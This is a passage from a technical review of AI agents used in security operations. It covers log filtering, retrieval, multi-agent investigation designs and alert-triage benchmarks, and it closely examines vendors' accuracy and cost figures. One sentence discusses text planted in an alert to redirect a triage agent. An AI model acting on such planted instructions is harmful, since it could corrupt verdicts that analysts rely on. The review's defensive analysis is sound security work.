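| UNSW-NB15 | network intrusions | F1 | 0.994 | 0.990 |
| HDFS | file-system logs | F1 | 0.941 | 0.980 |
| LANL | logins on a company-sized network | AUC | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| CERT | generated insider-threat data | AUC | 0.879 | 0.910 |

The Thunderbird, BGL and HDFS benchmarks test whether a model can find system faults, so they do little to measure whether it can find intruders. The LANL and CERT benchmarks, which mix a few malicious events with millions of harmless ones, are closest to Mambark's task, and Mambark scores slightly below earlier results on both.

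None of the scores gives recall when only one event in a million can pass the filter. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. It also depends on the threshold chosen and the mix of events in the test. Suppose a test has 10,000 attack events and 10,000 harmless ones, and a filter catches 99 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000. With 9,900 correct flags and 10 false ones, its F1 is 0.994, the same as Mambark's score on UNSW-NB15. On 10 billion events a day, the same filter would flag about 10 million harmless ones, a thousand times the quota of 10,000. Raising the threshold to meet the quota would lower recall by an unknown amount. A test with 10,000 harmless events is also too small to measure a false-positive rate of one in a million.

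AUC averages recall over false-positive rates from zero to 100 percent. Mambark would operate in the first millionth of that range, which contributes at most one millionth to the average. With an AUC of 0.987, recall at its cutoff could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 98.7 percent.

This problem also occurs in practice. Grislain uses the LANL result of a detector called Euler for comparison. *CyberGFM* (2026), which presents a competing detector, reports that Euler has an AUC of 0.972 on LANL but an average precision of only 0.063. Average precision is the mean of precision over all levels of recall, so most of what Euler flagged at a typical threshold was harmless. *CyberGFM* calls average precision far more important than AUC when attacks are this rare, and Datadog doesn't report it.

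The comparison on LANL is unreliable in any case. The dataset covers 58 days on a real network of about 16,000 machines, and Larroche found that six detectors tested on it had each used a different part. One was tested after removing a random selection of users whom the attackers never compromised. This automatically reduces false positives, but a real security team couldn't do it because it doesn't know in advance whose accounts are safe. Grislain doesn't describe how Datadog prepared the data.

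There is also some doubt about which version of Mambark achieved the scores. The surprise score requires no labels, but Grislain also describes a short round of extra training for each task, which teaches the model to identify events worth the agent's attention. This training normally requires labeled examples, which a company with few confirmed attacks in its logs may have trouble supplying.

### Tens of dollars a day

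Grislain's estimate that scoring costs tens of dollars a day is plausible. A model of this size needs roughly 200 million calculations per token. If each event is ten tokens long, scoring 10 billion events a day takes about 20 quintillion calculations, which a few GPUs can do.

Grislain gives the same figure, tens of dollars a day, for the agent, which is harder to believe. If the agent investigates 10,000 candidates a day for $50, each investigation costs half a cent. Cadet and colleagues list a price of $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, so half a cent buys about 1,700 input tokens. That covers about eight events at the 200 tokens per event assumed earlier, and leaves no money for writing an answer. Yet Grislain describes a full multistep investigation by a frontier model.

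Published costs for comparable work are mostly higher:

| Investigation | Cost of one | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog's agent at $50 a day | $0.005 | $50 |
| Cadet and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 | $0.008 | $80 |
| Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | $0.03–0.05 | $300–500 |
| Cadet and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | $0.12 | $1,200 |

Datadog could reach tens of dollars a day with a very cheap model, or by grouping many candidates into one investigation. But the post's figures are also inconsistent. Grislain says that running a frontier model on every event could cost tens of millions of dollars a day, and that the agent costs roughly four orders of magnitude less. That would be thousands of dollars a day, or tens of cents per investigation, which is closer to what a frontier model would cost. Tens of dollars a day would be six orders of magnitude less. The agent may cost more than advertised,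 but the design would make sense either way, since a company with 10 billion daily security events can probably afford $1,200 a day.

### Targeted queries and retrieval

Instead of scoring every event, a system can ask the logs specific questions. Cadet and colleagues built one that works as follows:

1. Run a library of prepared queries on the stored logs. Each query finds one kind of activity, such as file downloads, and counts and ranks the matches.
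2. Convert each query's result into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Convert the analyst's question in the same way and retrieve the seven results whose embeddings are most similar.
4. Give the question and the seven results to a language model, which answers and names the results it relied on.

In one test case, a machine was infected after its user downloaded a fake authenticator app. The queries reduced 3,694 events to a few short tables. One showed that the address 10.1.17.215 had triggered malware alerts, but not whose machine it was. A second, of login records, linked the address to a user called shutchenson, and a third showed it fetching a script from an outside server. The model combined these to name the user, the machine and the server. The alerts from the rule-based detection program would have been enough to answer only 40 percent of the questions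 on their own, because they contained no usernames or machine names.

The researchers tested eight models on 17 malware scenarios from public training exercises, with 94,948 log events and 129 questions. Recall here is the share of reference answers that a model found.

| Model | Recall with one result | Recall with seven results | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39% | 94% | $0.12 |
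| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 89% | $0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 81% | own hardware |
| Cisco Foundation-Sec-8B | 43% | 71% | own hardware |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 69% | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 68% | $0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 67% | $0.11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 44% | 64% | $0.01 |

Claude did worse than the GPT models when given a single result, partly because it tended to answer "Not found", which is reasonable when there is little evidence. It did much better than them when given seven results, mainly on questions that required combining several results. Fourteen results were no better than seven, and slightly worse for most models.

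Every scenario behind these figures contained an infection, and the questions, such as which machine was potentially infected, presupposed one. The models never had to decide whether an attack had happened, so the figures are not detection rates. Some models also found answers by listing too many items. On questions with several correct answers, 65 of the 221 items that GPT-5.2 named were in the reference set, compared with 107 of 141 for Claude. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 listed ordinary Microsoft addresses as possible attacker servers. The reference set leaves out some items that were suspicious, so the true precision is probably somewhat higher for all the models.

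To test whether retrieval was necessary, Cadet and colleagues also gave six of the models as many raw logs as would fit. Recall in the authenticator case fell from 100 to 50 percent for Claude and DeepSeek, and from between 56 and 69 percent to 38 percent for the GPT models. The researchers conclude that retrieval is essential, but the test offers limited support for this because it covers one scenario and the models read only the earliest 22 to 158 of the 3,694 logs, mostly from the machine starting up. They missed the attacker's servers because those appeared in later logs. All four GPT models received exactly 22 logs, although Sun and colleagues report a context of 8,192 tokens for GPT-4 and 128,000 for GPT-4o, so the limit probably came from the test setup. A fairer comparison would have had the models read all the logs in batches, which the researchers estimate would take 192 model calls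 instead of 8.

### Where retrieval fails

Cadet and colleagues sort the missed answers into three types. In the first, no query extracts the evidence. For example, one query returned only the ten most frequent addresses, and in one scenario the attacker's address was not among them, so no model could have found it. Nothing in the results indicated that the list was incomplete.

In the second case, a query finds the evidence, but the evidence doesn't reach the model or the answer gets cut off. When the researchers raised the limit on prompt length from 20,000 to 60,000 characters, recall in the largest scenario rose from 27 to 98 percent.

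The third type is faulty reasoning about evidence the model did receive. GPT-4 once gave a computer's account name when asked about a person, and a clearer question fixed the error. Most of the models are now well behind the best available, so reasoning errors should have become rarer, but better models would not help with the missing eleventh address.

The researchers developed the query library for the attacks in their tests and checked each query against known attack data. This library and a second one, for attacks on Microsoft login systems, together cover 16 of the roughly 200 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attacker behavior. So the 94 percent describes how well the system reconstructs attacks its builders had prepared for. The first type of failure would probably be much more common on an unfamiliar attack. This is Grislain's objection to searching, and a good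 reason to use anomaly scores alongside queries, despite the doubts about Mambark's recall.

### Suspicious half-hours

Sun and colleagues combine several methods in SHIELD, a system that looks for attacks in the activity logs of individual computers. A small model learns from logs recorded when no attack was taking place, then gives every new event an anomaly score. SHIELD divides the log into 30-minute windows and averages the scores of the highest-scoring tenth of events in each. It keeps up to three windows with the highest averages, as long as those averages exceed a threshold based on normal activity.

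Scoring whole windows has the advantage of keeping ordinary-looking events next to strange ones. But it keeps at most 90 minutes of the log, so it could discard most of the evidence of an intruder who works for a few minutes each day. Three windows can also be too much to read. In one test on data from DARPA, the US defense research agency, the selection reduced about 9.5 million events to 1.2 million.

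SHIELD therefore groups repeated events, as described below, and uses a language model to pick out suspicious command lines. It then adds as many as 500 related events and gives these to the model to investigate, along with a profile of what the machine's programs normally do.

As a result, the system raises few false alarms but misses a lot. The table shows how many of the attack-related files, programs and addresses it found in the three DARPA tests.

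| Test | Found by SHIELD | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 15 of 47 | 0 |
| THEIA | 68 of 123 | 3 |
| TRACE | 723 of 756 | 3 |

An older detector, Flash, found 43 of the 47 items on CADETS but also raised 17,272 false alarms. Most analysts would prefer SHIELD's result. It found only 15 of the items, but those may well be enough to reveal the attack and start a search for the rest.

It isn't clear how many of the misses were due to the selection. On THEIA, 50 of the 55 missed items involved the same incomplete command, with too little context for the model to recognize it as malicious. In a different test, Sun and colleagues traced a loss to the step that picks out suspicious command lines, which had removed malicious events. Precision rose from 0.88 to 0.96 when they switched that step off. They still needed it on the large THEIA log, because without it the input didn't fit into the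 model's context window.

### Summaries

A summary keeps some information about every event but drops the individual records. In SHIELD, if a program reads the same file three times, the three events become one row with the times of the first and last reads and a count of three. Ordinary code does this, so the counts are exact, whereas a language model summarizing the same events in prose could leave some out or invent details.

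Even an exact summary loses information. In the IcedID case, Cadet and colleagues found that the infected machine had contacted the attacker's server about every 302 seconds, varying by less than a second, in more than 69 sessions. People don't browse the web that regularly, so the pattern is strong evidence of an automated program. A row with the first time, the last time and a count would give the average interval but not the regularity. To see that, someone would have to add a measure of variation to the summary in advance or go back to the original events.

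### Testing what a shorter log preserves

A direct way to test a filter is to give a model the same task with the full log and with the filtered one. In *LogSieve*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) did this with software build logs, the records a computer produces while compiling and testing a program. They took the logs of 20 failed Android app builds and labeled all 14,646 lines by hand, marking whether each helped to explain the failure. Removing the unhelpful lines shortened the logs by 42 percent on average. They then asked GPT-4o to categorize each failure from the full log and from the shortened one, and counted how often the two answers matched.

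| Method | Same category as with the full log |
|---|---|
| LogSieve (unhelpful lines removed) | 16 of 20 |
| Random lines removed | 14 of 20 |
| LogZip (repetitive structure compressed) | 4 of 20 |

Careful labeling beat random deletion by only two logs out of 20, which could easily be chance. Build logs seem so repetitive that a model can usually still identify the problem with two-fifths of the lines removed. LogZip's poor result is more informative because it shows that a method for saving storage space can make a log much harder for a model to interpret. The researchers had no independent record of the correct categories, so a match could also mean that GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer twice. They also required an exact match, so some mismatches may only be differences in wording.

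Barnes and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to label the lines, with about 97 percent accuracy. Lines from the same build could appear in both the training and test data, which may have inflated that figure.

The results probably don't carry over to security logs, because a failed build usually produces an error message, while an intruder tries to avoid causing one. The labeling guidelines also treated timestamps, downloads of outside software and environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) as unhelpful. That makes sense for explaining why a build failed, but if an attacker had slipped malicious code into one of the downloads, an investigator would want to see those lines early on.

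## Dividing an investigation among several agents

After the filters pick out an alert, a single agent with a search tool can investigate what happened. Many teams instead split the work among several agents. For example, one agent reads login records, another reads activity on laptops, and a third writes the conclusion.

The agents in such a team are often the same model with different instructions. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) describes a workflow with three components, each of which is a new call to the model with its own prompt. The components are separate because each has its own context, so the designer has to decide what the agents pass on to one another, as well as who chooses each step.

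### Three arrangements

Suppose an alert reports that an accountant's account logged in from a new country at 02:10 and then downloaded 900 files.

In a fixed sequence, the designer chooses the steps in advance. One agent might collect the account's recent activity, a second might summarize it, and a third might read the summary and give a verdict. This design is cheap to run and easy to test, but the agents can't change the steps when they find something unexpected. If the summary leaves out an email about the accountant's business trip, the third agent judges the login without it. The verdict step in Eilertsen and colleagues' workflow has this problem because it receives only the summary. It can send the case back for more searching, but the researchers allow only two rounds in total.

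A coordinator is a model that chooses the next step after each specialist's answer. It might have an identity specialist check whether the login came from the accountant's usual phone and, if it didn't, have a file specialist check what the 900 files contained. Information can get lost in both directions. The coordinator's request may not include the reason for it, so the identity specialist may not report that the same unfamiliar phone also logged in to a second account. The coordinator usually receives the specialists' findings but not the records behind them.

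Agents can investigate in parallel, each searching its own source, with a program or another model merging their findings before the next step is chosen. This saves time, but the agents can't use one another's discoveries. If the identity specialist finds the attacker's address after two minutes, the network specialist may already have finished searching without it. The program or model that merges the findings can also count three reports of the same login as three independent pieces of evidence.

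Some teams reduce these losses by having every agent read and write one shared record. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that most multi-agent systems for alert triage do this. The paper uses a different structure because an early mistake in a shared record can mislead every later agent.

There is also a mathematical argument against handoffs, which *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) bases on a result called the data processing inequality. Let X be what really happened, Y the evidence that the first agent read, and Z the report it wrote from that evidence. Then

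`I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)`

where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. A second agent that receives only Z can't have more information about X than an agent that receives Y. However, the inequality doesn't describe how well a model uses the information it has. Models miss details in long contexts, so a good one-page report may be more useful to them than hundreds of pages of logs. The inequality also stops applying to the second agent if it has its own search tool.

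### Elastic's three agents

Elastic's own security team uses a fixed sequence, which it calls Agent Brainstorm:

1. Ordinary queries gather background. They fetch the triage instructions that the detection rule's author wrote, details about the user from the personnel system, and the past 30 days of closed cases from the same rule, including the analysts' reasons for closing them.
2. A pattern agent compares the alert with those past cases. It has no tools. It returns a short structured record with the percentage of past cases that were harmless, notes on patterns, a recommended severity, and whether the user is a new hire or about to leave.
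3. An investigator reads this record, the rule's instructions and the alert, then runs its own queries. Its report contains a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 100 percent, its findings and the text of every query it ran. It also has to explain whether the alert fits the pattern agent's analysis.
4. A summarizer, also without tools, combines the report and the pattern record into the comment that the analyst reads.

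Elastic calls all three agents, although only the investigator chooses its own steps. Ordinary software starts each one when the previous one finishes.

Each handoff loses some information. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times with 48 false positives. The pattern agent would report that 96 percent were harmless, but the investigator also needs details of how the other two differed. It gets them only if the pattern agent includes them in its notes or the investigator looks up the cases itself. The summarizer then receives the investigator's report and the queries but not the query results, so it can't detect when the investigator has misread a result. Its prompt also specifies a one- or two-sentence version for an analyst "who has 5 seconds", with "no hedging". This version can therefore make an uncertain finding sound certain, although the confidence percentage still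 appears above it.

Elastic reports that the share of correct verdicts rose from 60 to 92 percent after this sequence launched. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the reason the analyst chose when closing the case, so the figure measures agreement with analysts, who may be wrong or may have been influenced by the summary. Elastic, which operates the system, made the comparison itself from a dashboard of closed cases. It doesn't say how many cases the comparison covers or how many were real attacks.

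The increase also doesn't show that three agents are better than one, because Elastic introduced the new sequence and the additional context at the same time. Elastic kept the same model and credits the improvement to the context, since its earlier agents had only the alert and the logs they could search. To separate the two effects, Elastic would have to give a single agent the same instructions, personnel data and past cases.

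Elastic says it uses three agents to reduce cost. A member of the team compared them with a single agent that had many skills, which are sets of instructions that an agent loads when needed, and found that the separate agents used far fewer tokens. Elastic fetches data in advance because that is faster and cheaper than having an agent search for it. It also says that text planted in an alert can't override the pattern agent's behavior, since that agent has no tools. This claim is too strong, because planted text could still change what the agent writes.

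Fetching data in advance saves less if the agents fetch it again. In a separate post on reducing costs, Elastic says its agents frequently repeated queries whose results were already in their context, until the team told them not to.

### Why a long conversation costs so much

Elastic's team also runs a larger pipeline with specialist agents for Windows, macOS, cloud services and other areas. Jewitt's *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* compares its cost with that of one general agent that could load any of 14 skills. Investigating a Windows alert cost $0.69 with the specialists and $3.42 with the general agent.

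Dividing an investigation among several agents can reduce the total text they process, because every model call includes the whole conversation so far. Suppose each call adds one unit of text. A single agent that makes twelve calls processes 1 + 2 + ... + 12 = 78 units. Three agents that start with empty contexts and make four calls each process 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units apiece, or 30 in total, plus whatever they pass to one another.

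Jewitt's measurements fit this pattern closely. He sent four macOS alerts to the macOS specialist and to the general agent:

| Average per alert | macOS specialist | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 4 | 12 |
| Tokens | 43,333 | 346,767 |
| Time | 41 seconds | 148 seconds |
| Alerts where it traced which program started the suspicious one | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

But each alert in this test needed only one specialist, so the test compares one agent with another. The specialist's prompt contained the steps, whereas the general agent had to load them and spent more than half its calls deliberating without gathering new evidence. A single agent with the right steps in its prompt would presumably save just as much on these alerts.

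For the Windows comparison, Jewitt estimated the team's token use by adding the median counts for the specialists and a final reviewer. The sum appears to leave out the initial triage agent, which uses about 50,000 tokens according to Elastic. Including it would reduce the team's token advantage from 5.7 times to about 4 times. Jewitt warns that the samples are small, and the comparison doesn't measure whether the verdicts were right.

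Better instructions can also reduce model calls a lot without changing how the work is divided. One of Elastic's forensic agents had a "hard cap" of 12 rounds in its prompt and made 14 to 19 model calls anyway. After the team replaced the cap with a list of three steps followed by the verdict, the agent made 7 to 9.

### Who sees the raw evidence

Elastic does not let the specialists in its larger pipeline give verdicts. It instructs the macOS specialist, for example, to report what happened on the machine without calling it benign or malicious. A final reviewer reads all the findings and gives the verdict. This is meant to keep one specialist's interpretation from biasing the decision. The separation is incomplete, however, because the reviewer also sees the initial triage agent's assessment.

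Elastic doesn't let the final reviewer search the logs because it wants the verdict to rest only on evidence already in the case file. As a result, the reviewer can't fill any gaps in that evidence. For example, the macOS specialist has 120 seconds and traces at most two steps back through the programs that led to the suspicious one. It also stops tracing at busy programs such as Python and Terminal. If a malicious Python script started the suspicious program, the case file may mention Python but not what launched it.

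Slack's security team uses a coordinator that can ask follow-up questions. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* explains that the team began in May 2025 with one agent and a 300-word prompt. The results were sometimes excellent, but at other times the agent jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling it to question its evidence helped only somewhat, so the team gave that task to a separate agent.

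In the current design, a director agent asks questions and four experts search for answers in their own areas: access, cloud systems, code and threat intelligence. A critic then checks the experts' findings against the queries and results behind them, and scores each one for credibility. It builds a timeline from the most credible findings, and the director uses this timeline to choose the next question. The director questions all four experts at once at first, and later one at a time.

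Slack uses cheap models for the experts, a mid-priced one for the critic and an expensive one for the director. This saves money because the experts read the raw data, which takes the most tokens. But it also means the strongest model sees the least evidence. If an expert overlooks a clue and the critic doesn't notice, the director can't recognize it.

The critic sometimes catches an expert's mistake. In one investigation, an expert judged that a program handled its credentials securely, but the critic saw that a credential was visible in a command line. The director then shifted the investigation to this problem, which was real but unrelated to the original alert. But the critic can only check searches that an expert ran, so it can't find evidence in a log that nobody opened. Slack gives no accuracy figures, and one success doesn't show how often the critic misses an error or discards a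 correct finding.

### Merging findings with a rule

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) compares a team of agents with a single agent in a controlled test. In the team, an orchestrator manages the run, and a behavior agent assigns each alert to one or more of seven workflows, such as credential changes or logins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in time. An evidence agent for each workflow queries the logs and other company systems, and a reasoning agent writes the report.

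The system escalates an alert if any workflow does. This prevents strong evidence found by only one workflow from being outvoted, but it also raises the false alarm rate. If three workflows each wrongly escalate 10 percent of harmless alerts, and their errors are independent, the system escalates about 27 percent of harmless alerts.

The researchers, from George Mason University and the security company Fluency Security, used a dataset of several thousand investigations from company SOCs, with the alerts, the analysts' steps and their final decisions. They compared CORTEX with a model that read the alert and answered without tools, and with a single agent that had the same tools and the same limits on tool calls and turns as CORTEX.

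| | Model without tools | Single agent with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on alerts that needed action | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Reported false-positive rate | 29.8% | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Tool calls per alert | 0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Tokens per alert | 2,100 | 4,152 | 23,600 |
| Median time per alert | 28 s | 44.6 s | 152.4 s |

CORTEX clearly did better than the single agent, but it used 5.7 times as many tokens. The single agent made only 1.3 tool calls on average, so it may have stopped too early, and a better prompt could have corrected that. The evidence agents also followed calibrated checks for each workflow, such as escalating an unusual cloud login if its risk score exceeded 1,000 and there was recent activity. Wei and colleagues describe giving the single agent instructions and worked examples, but don't say whether it had these checks. The gain could therefore come from the extra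 tokens, the checks or the division of work.

The error figures are also hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues say they compute the false-positive rate on "non-actionable predictions" that disagree with the correct label. Taken literally, those are real cases the system wrongly dismissed, but they discuss the figure as a rate of false alarms. They also list recall among their measures but don't report it, so readers can't tell how many real attacks each system missed.

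### Passing references between agents

Agents from different makers need a shared format for requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides one between agents and tools, according to a Google Cloud guide to security workflows, and Agent2Agent (A2A) provides one for messages between agents. Neither protocol determines which agent should run next or what it may do. Forrester's *MCP Doesn't Stand For "Many Critical Problems"* warns that some security professionals mistake these protocols for systems that control agents or set policy.

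The telecom company Orange uses both in a system that monitors its 5G core, the central part of a mobile network. Willem Berroubache, who leads security architecture for this core, describes five agents in InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*. Before any of them uses a language model, a small anomaly detector scores the incoming data and passes on only unusual samples. The system keeps only summary statistics about the rest, so the agents can't go back to the original data.

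Suppose an unusual signal appears on a machine that carries customers' data traffic. A triage agent queries a context agent about the machine's role and recent history. If the pattern is new, the triage agent has one agent write a rule to detect it while another proposes a way to contain it. A reviewer agent then checks both proposals against written policy and approves them, rejects them or passes them to a person.

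The message from the triage agent contains the observation, a novelty score, a deadline and a tracking number. It also contains references that the receiving agent uses to look up the machine's details through MCP, rather than the details themselves. This keeps messages short and avoids losing information through summarizing. But an inventory lookup returns the current record, which may have changed since the signal appeared. If someone has reassigned the machine in the meantime, two agents working on the same case could receive different facts.

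Berroubache objects to using one large model for everything partly because a single edit to its prompt can change how the whole SOC behaves. With narrow agents, a team can change and test each one separately. That is a good reason to divide the work even if the verdicts are no more accurate.

He reports that the average times to detect and respond to incidents each fell by about 40 percent. The agents also wrote more than 80 detection rules, and the human work per rule fell from three hours to about 15 minutes. These figures come from the operator and compare the system with the company's previous one, not with a single agent. It is unclear how much of the system was in regular use. The InfoQ article calls it a current production pattern, but in a June post for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026), Berroubache described it as "in active development with a rollout underway".

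### Leaving the plan to the model

Anthropic (2026) describes a much less prescriptive system, CLUE, in a May post about its own security team. CLUE first triages every incoming alert and can consult internal messages, documents and code as well as logs, for example to check whether colleagues had discussed planned maintenance. In a longer investigation, an orchestrator has sub-agents run queries in parallel and then combines their findings.

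Anthropic's team limits which tools and data Claude can use but leaves the strategy to the model. It decided against fixed playbooks after seeing Claude take useful routes that the team wouldn't have prescribed. Elastic wants the same alert to lead to the same steps every time, whereas Anthropic accepts that the steps may vary from day to day and is trying several strategies in parallel to compare their results. Elastic's approach seems better for common alerts whose steps are well known, and Anthropic's for unfamiliar ones, although varying the steps makes a poor result harder to reproduce.

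Anthropic says an investigation takes three to four minutes and averages 25 tool calls. In 30 days CLUE made about 27,000 tool calls, which implies roughly 1,100 investigations. The company estimates the work would have taken people 1,870 hours, or about an hour and three-quarters per investigation. That estimate counts every step CLUE took as work a person would have done, but an analyst might have reached the same answer with fewer queries.

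The false-positive rate fell from about one in three alerts to 7 percent. That would be a large improvement, but a system can also lower this rate by dismissing real attacks, and Anthropic doesn't report how many the system missed. These figures come from the operator, as do those from Elastic and Orange, and Anthropic says it is still working out how to measure accuracy.

### Several agents against one with the same budget

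A fair comparison of one agent with a team would give both the same model, data, tools and total number of tokens. In security, *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers, who work for Legion Security, wrote 74 attack scenarios and inserted them into the activity of simulated companies, one of which has more than 300 employees and 600,000 events. The agents start from a short alert and have to find out what happened.

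Five designs performed similarly in a test with GPT-5.5 and a limit of 20 model calls. In the simplest, one agent alternates freely between reasoning and searching. The multi-agent design has a coordinator and six specialists, each with only the tools for its own area. The designs' reports contained 82 to 88 percent of the attack's indicators (the addresses, domains, links and email accounts involved). Of the indicators they listed, 61 to 72 percent belonged to the attack.

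The researchers also tried four other models. Each cell in the table shows the simple single agent's figure first and the team's second.

| Model | Attack events found while searching | Indicators named in the report | Precision of the named indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83% / 75% | 79% / 100% | 75% / 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88% / 81% | 80% / 99% | 52% / 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% / 64% | 75% / 94% | 71% / 85% |
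| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% / 71% | 82% / 99% | 56% / 40% |

With every model, the team found fewer of the attack's events than the single agent did but named more of its indicators. With three of the four models, it also named a larger share of harmless ones. This may be because each specialist reports its own suspicious addresses and the coordinator includes them all. A SOC might prefer the team for blocking every attacker address and the single agent for finding out what the attacker did.

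These results call for caution because each scenario ran only once per model and the researchers left out failed runs. They don't say whether the limit of 20 calls applied to the whole team or to each agent, so some designs may have been allowed more calls than others. The results table also labels the third design as multi-agent, but the text describes it as a single agent that alternates between planning and acting.

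Amouyal and colleagues found a clearer difference when they compared the agents with a fixed series of searches, based on experts' playbooks, followed by one model call to write the report. The agents did significantly better. Letting a model choose some of the searches therefore seems to matter more than how many agents share the work.

Eilertsen and colleagues ran a smaller controlled test on logs from two half-hour periods on one web server, one with an attack and one without. Their workflow splits the task into three model calls and also supplies the log queries. It was significantly more accurate than the same model without the workflow, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the task.

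Outside security, tests that give one agent and a team of agents equal computation mostly favor the single agent or find no difference. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* reports that one agent matched or beat several on questions that require combining facts, when both had the same number of tokens for reasoning. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a team with a planner, an executor and a critic on 134 simulated household tasks. The team did no better than one agent with the same number of model calls. When the team used two to three times as much computation as the single agent, both scored 73.9 percent.

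*PACE* (2026) pools results from many such studies. In 114 comparisons that controlled the amount of reasoning, multi-agent systems trailed single agents by an average of 0.012, or roughly one percentage point. The gap widened to 0.051 in 360 comparisons with baselines that sampled several answers from a model. A team that has the resources to run six specialist agents should therefore also test running one good agent several times.

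The average combines different results for different kinds of task. *PACE* describes a study in which several agents did better at financial research that they could split into independent parts, but worse at planning and software tasks where each step depended on the last. Security investigations contain both kinds of work. Searching six log sources for the same address is easy to divide, but following a stolen credential from one machine to the next is hard to divide because each search depends on what the previous one found.

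## Closing an alert or passing it to a person

Whether one agent or several investigate an alert, the system must then dismiss it or escalate it to an analyst. If it escalates a harmless alert, an analyst spends some time checking and closing it. If it dismisses a real attack, the attacker carries on, and nobody may ever look at the alert again. Wrong dismissals are also harder to learn from, because analysts discover wrong escalations during their normal work but learn of wrong dismissals only if the team rechecks closed alerts or the damage becomes visible.

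Let p be the probability that an alert comes from a real attack, E the cost of having an analyst read it, and M the extra damage if nobody does. Escalating costs E and dismissing costs p × M on average, so escalating is cheaper whenever

`p > E / M`

If reading an alert costs $30 and missing an attack costs $60,000, an agent should pass an alert to a person whenever the chance of an attack is above one in 2,000. An alert that is 99.9 percent likely to be harmless still has a one in 1,000 chance of being an attack, so the agent should pass it on.

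Few teams could follow this rule exactly, because E rises with the number of escalations. Once analysts have more alerts than they can read, each extra one they read leaves another unread, and someone who has just closed fifty false alarms may read the next alert less carefully. Sophos' *Where AI in the SOC Is Actually Delivering* cites a 2025 SANS survey in which 73 percent of security teams named false positives as their top detection challenge. A practical measure of a system is how many attacks it misses when it escalates no more alerts than the analysts can handle.

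F1 doesn't answer that question. With TP for attacks caught, FP for false alarms and FN for missed attacks, it equals

`F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)`

so a missed attack counts exactly as much as a false alarm. Researchers mostly rank triage systems by F1 or accuracy, and the order can change when one counts missed attacks instead.

### ALERT-BENCH

In October 2026, researchers from Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University published a test of this decision, ALERT-BENCH, in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed public recordings of network activity during a staged attack into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, which raised alerts as it would in a live SOC. An agent receives one alert and has to find the rest of the evidence itself. It can list related alerts, search for an address or username, count alerts by type, look for unusual spikes and look up which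 machine is which. It must then escalate the alert or dismiss it.

The main test has 1,247 alerts from four days; 225 belong to the attack and 1,022 are harmless. Most of the harmless ones report successful mail logins, encrypted connections or generic events. The researchers tested five common ways of organizing a model's work, all with GPT-4.1 and the same tools. The counts below for ReAct and Self-Refine are derived from the paper's other totals.

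| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 0.74 |
| Self-Refine | investigates, then reviews and revises its decision | 115 (51.1%) | 0.55 |
| ReAct | chooses each search after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 0.62 |
| Self-Consistency | runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 0.62 |
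| Chain-of-Verification | investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 0.37 |

The simplest method missed the fewest attacks and was the cheapest, at 5,075 tokens per alert. Chain-of-Verification used 33,438 tokens and missed the most.

The methods often missed different attack alerts. All five missed the same 26, but at least one escalated each of the other 199. A SOC could run all five and escalate an alert if any method does. It would miss 26 attack alerts instead of Direct-Prompt's 91, and analysts would read 342 alerts instead of about 135. The combination's F1 is 0.70, below Direct-Prompt's 0.74, but many teams would accept reading 207 more alerts to catch 65 more attack alerts. They would also have to pay for all five investigations.

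### Why the agents dismissed real attacks

ReAct and Direct-Prompt dismissed attack alerts much more often when their searches found no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when no search found a record, and 30.3 percent when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0 and 27.6 percent. For harmless alerts, the dismissal rates in the two cases differed by at most 2.8 percentage points.

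An empty result means only that nothing matched that search. The agent may have used the wrong machine name or too short a time window. Across the five methods, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without retrieving any records. Of these, 937 (82 percent) were harmless, the same share as among all alerts in the test, so dismissing alerts at random would have been right just as often.

Searching for longer didn't reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5 percent of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9 percent after two empty results. This is a correlation, and some attacks may have left little to find. But AIDA, a system the researchers built afterwards with the same search tools, got an empty result in only 10 of the 225 attack investigations, compared with 97 to 208 for the five methods, so there was something to find in most cases.

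Having the model review its own decisions introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 correct ones wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model retrieved no new records during the review, so it was only reinterpreting what it had already read.

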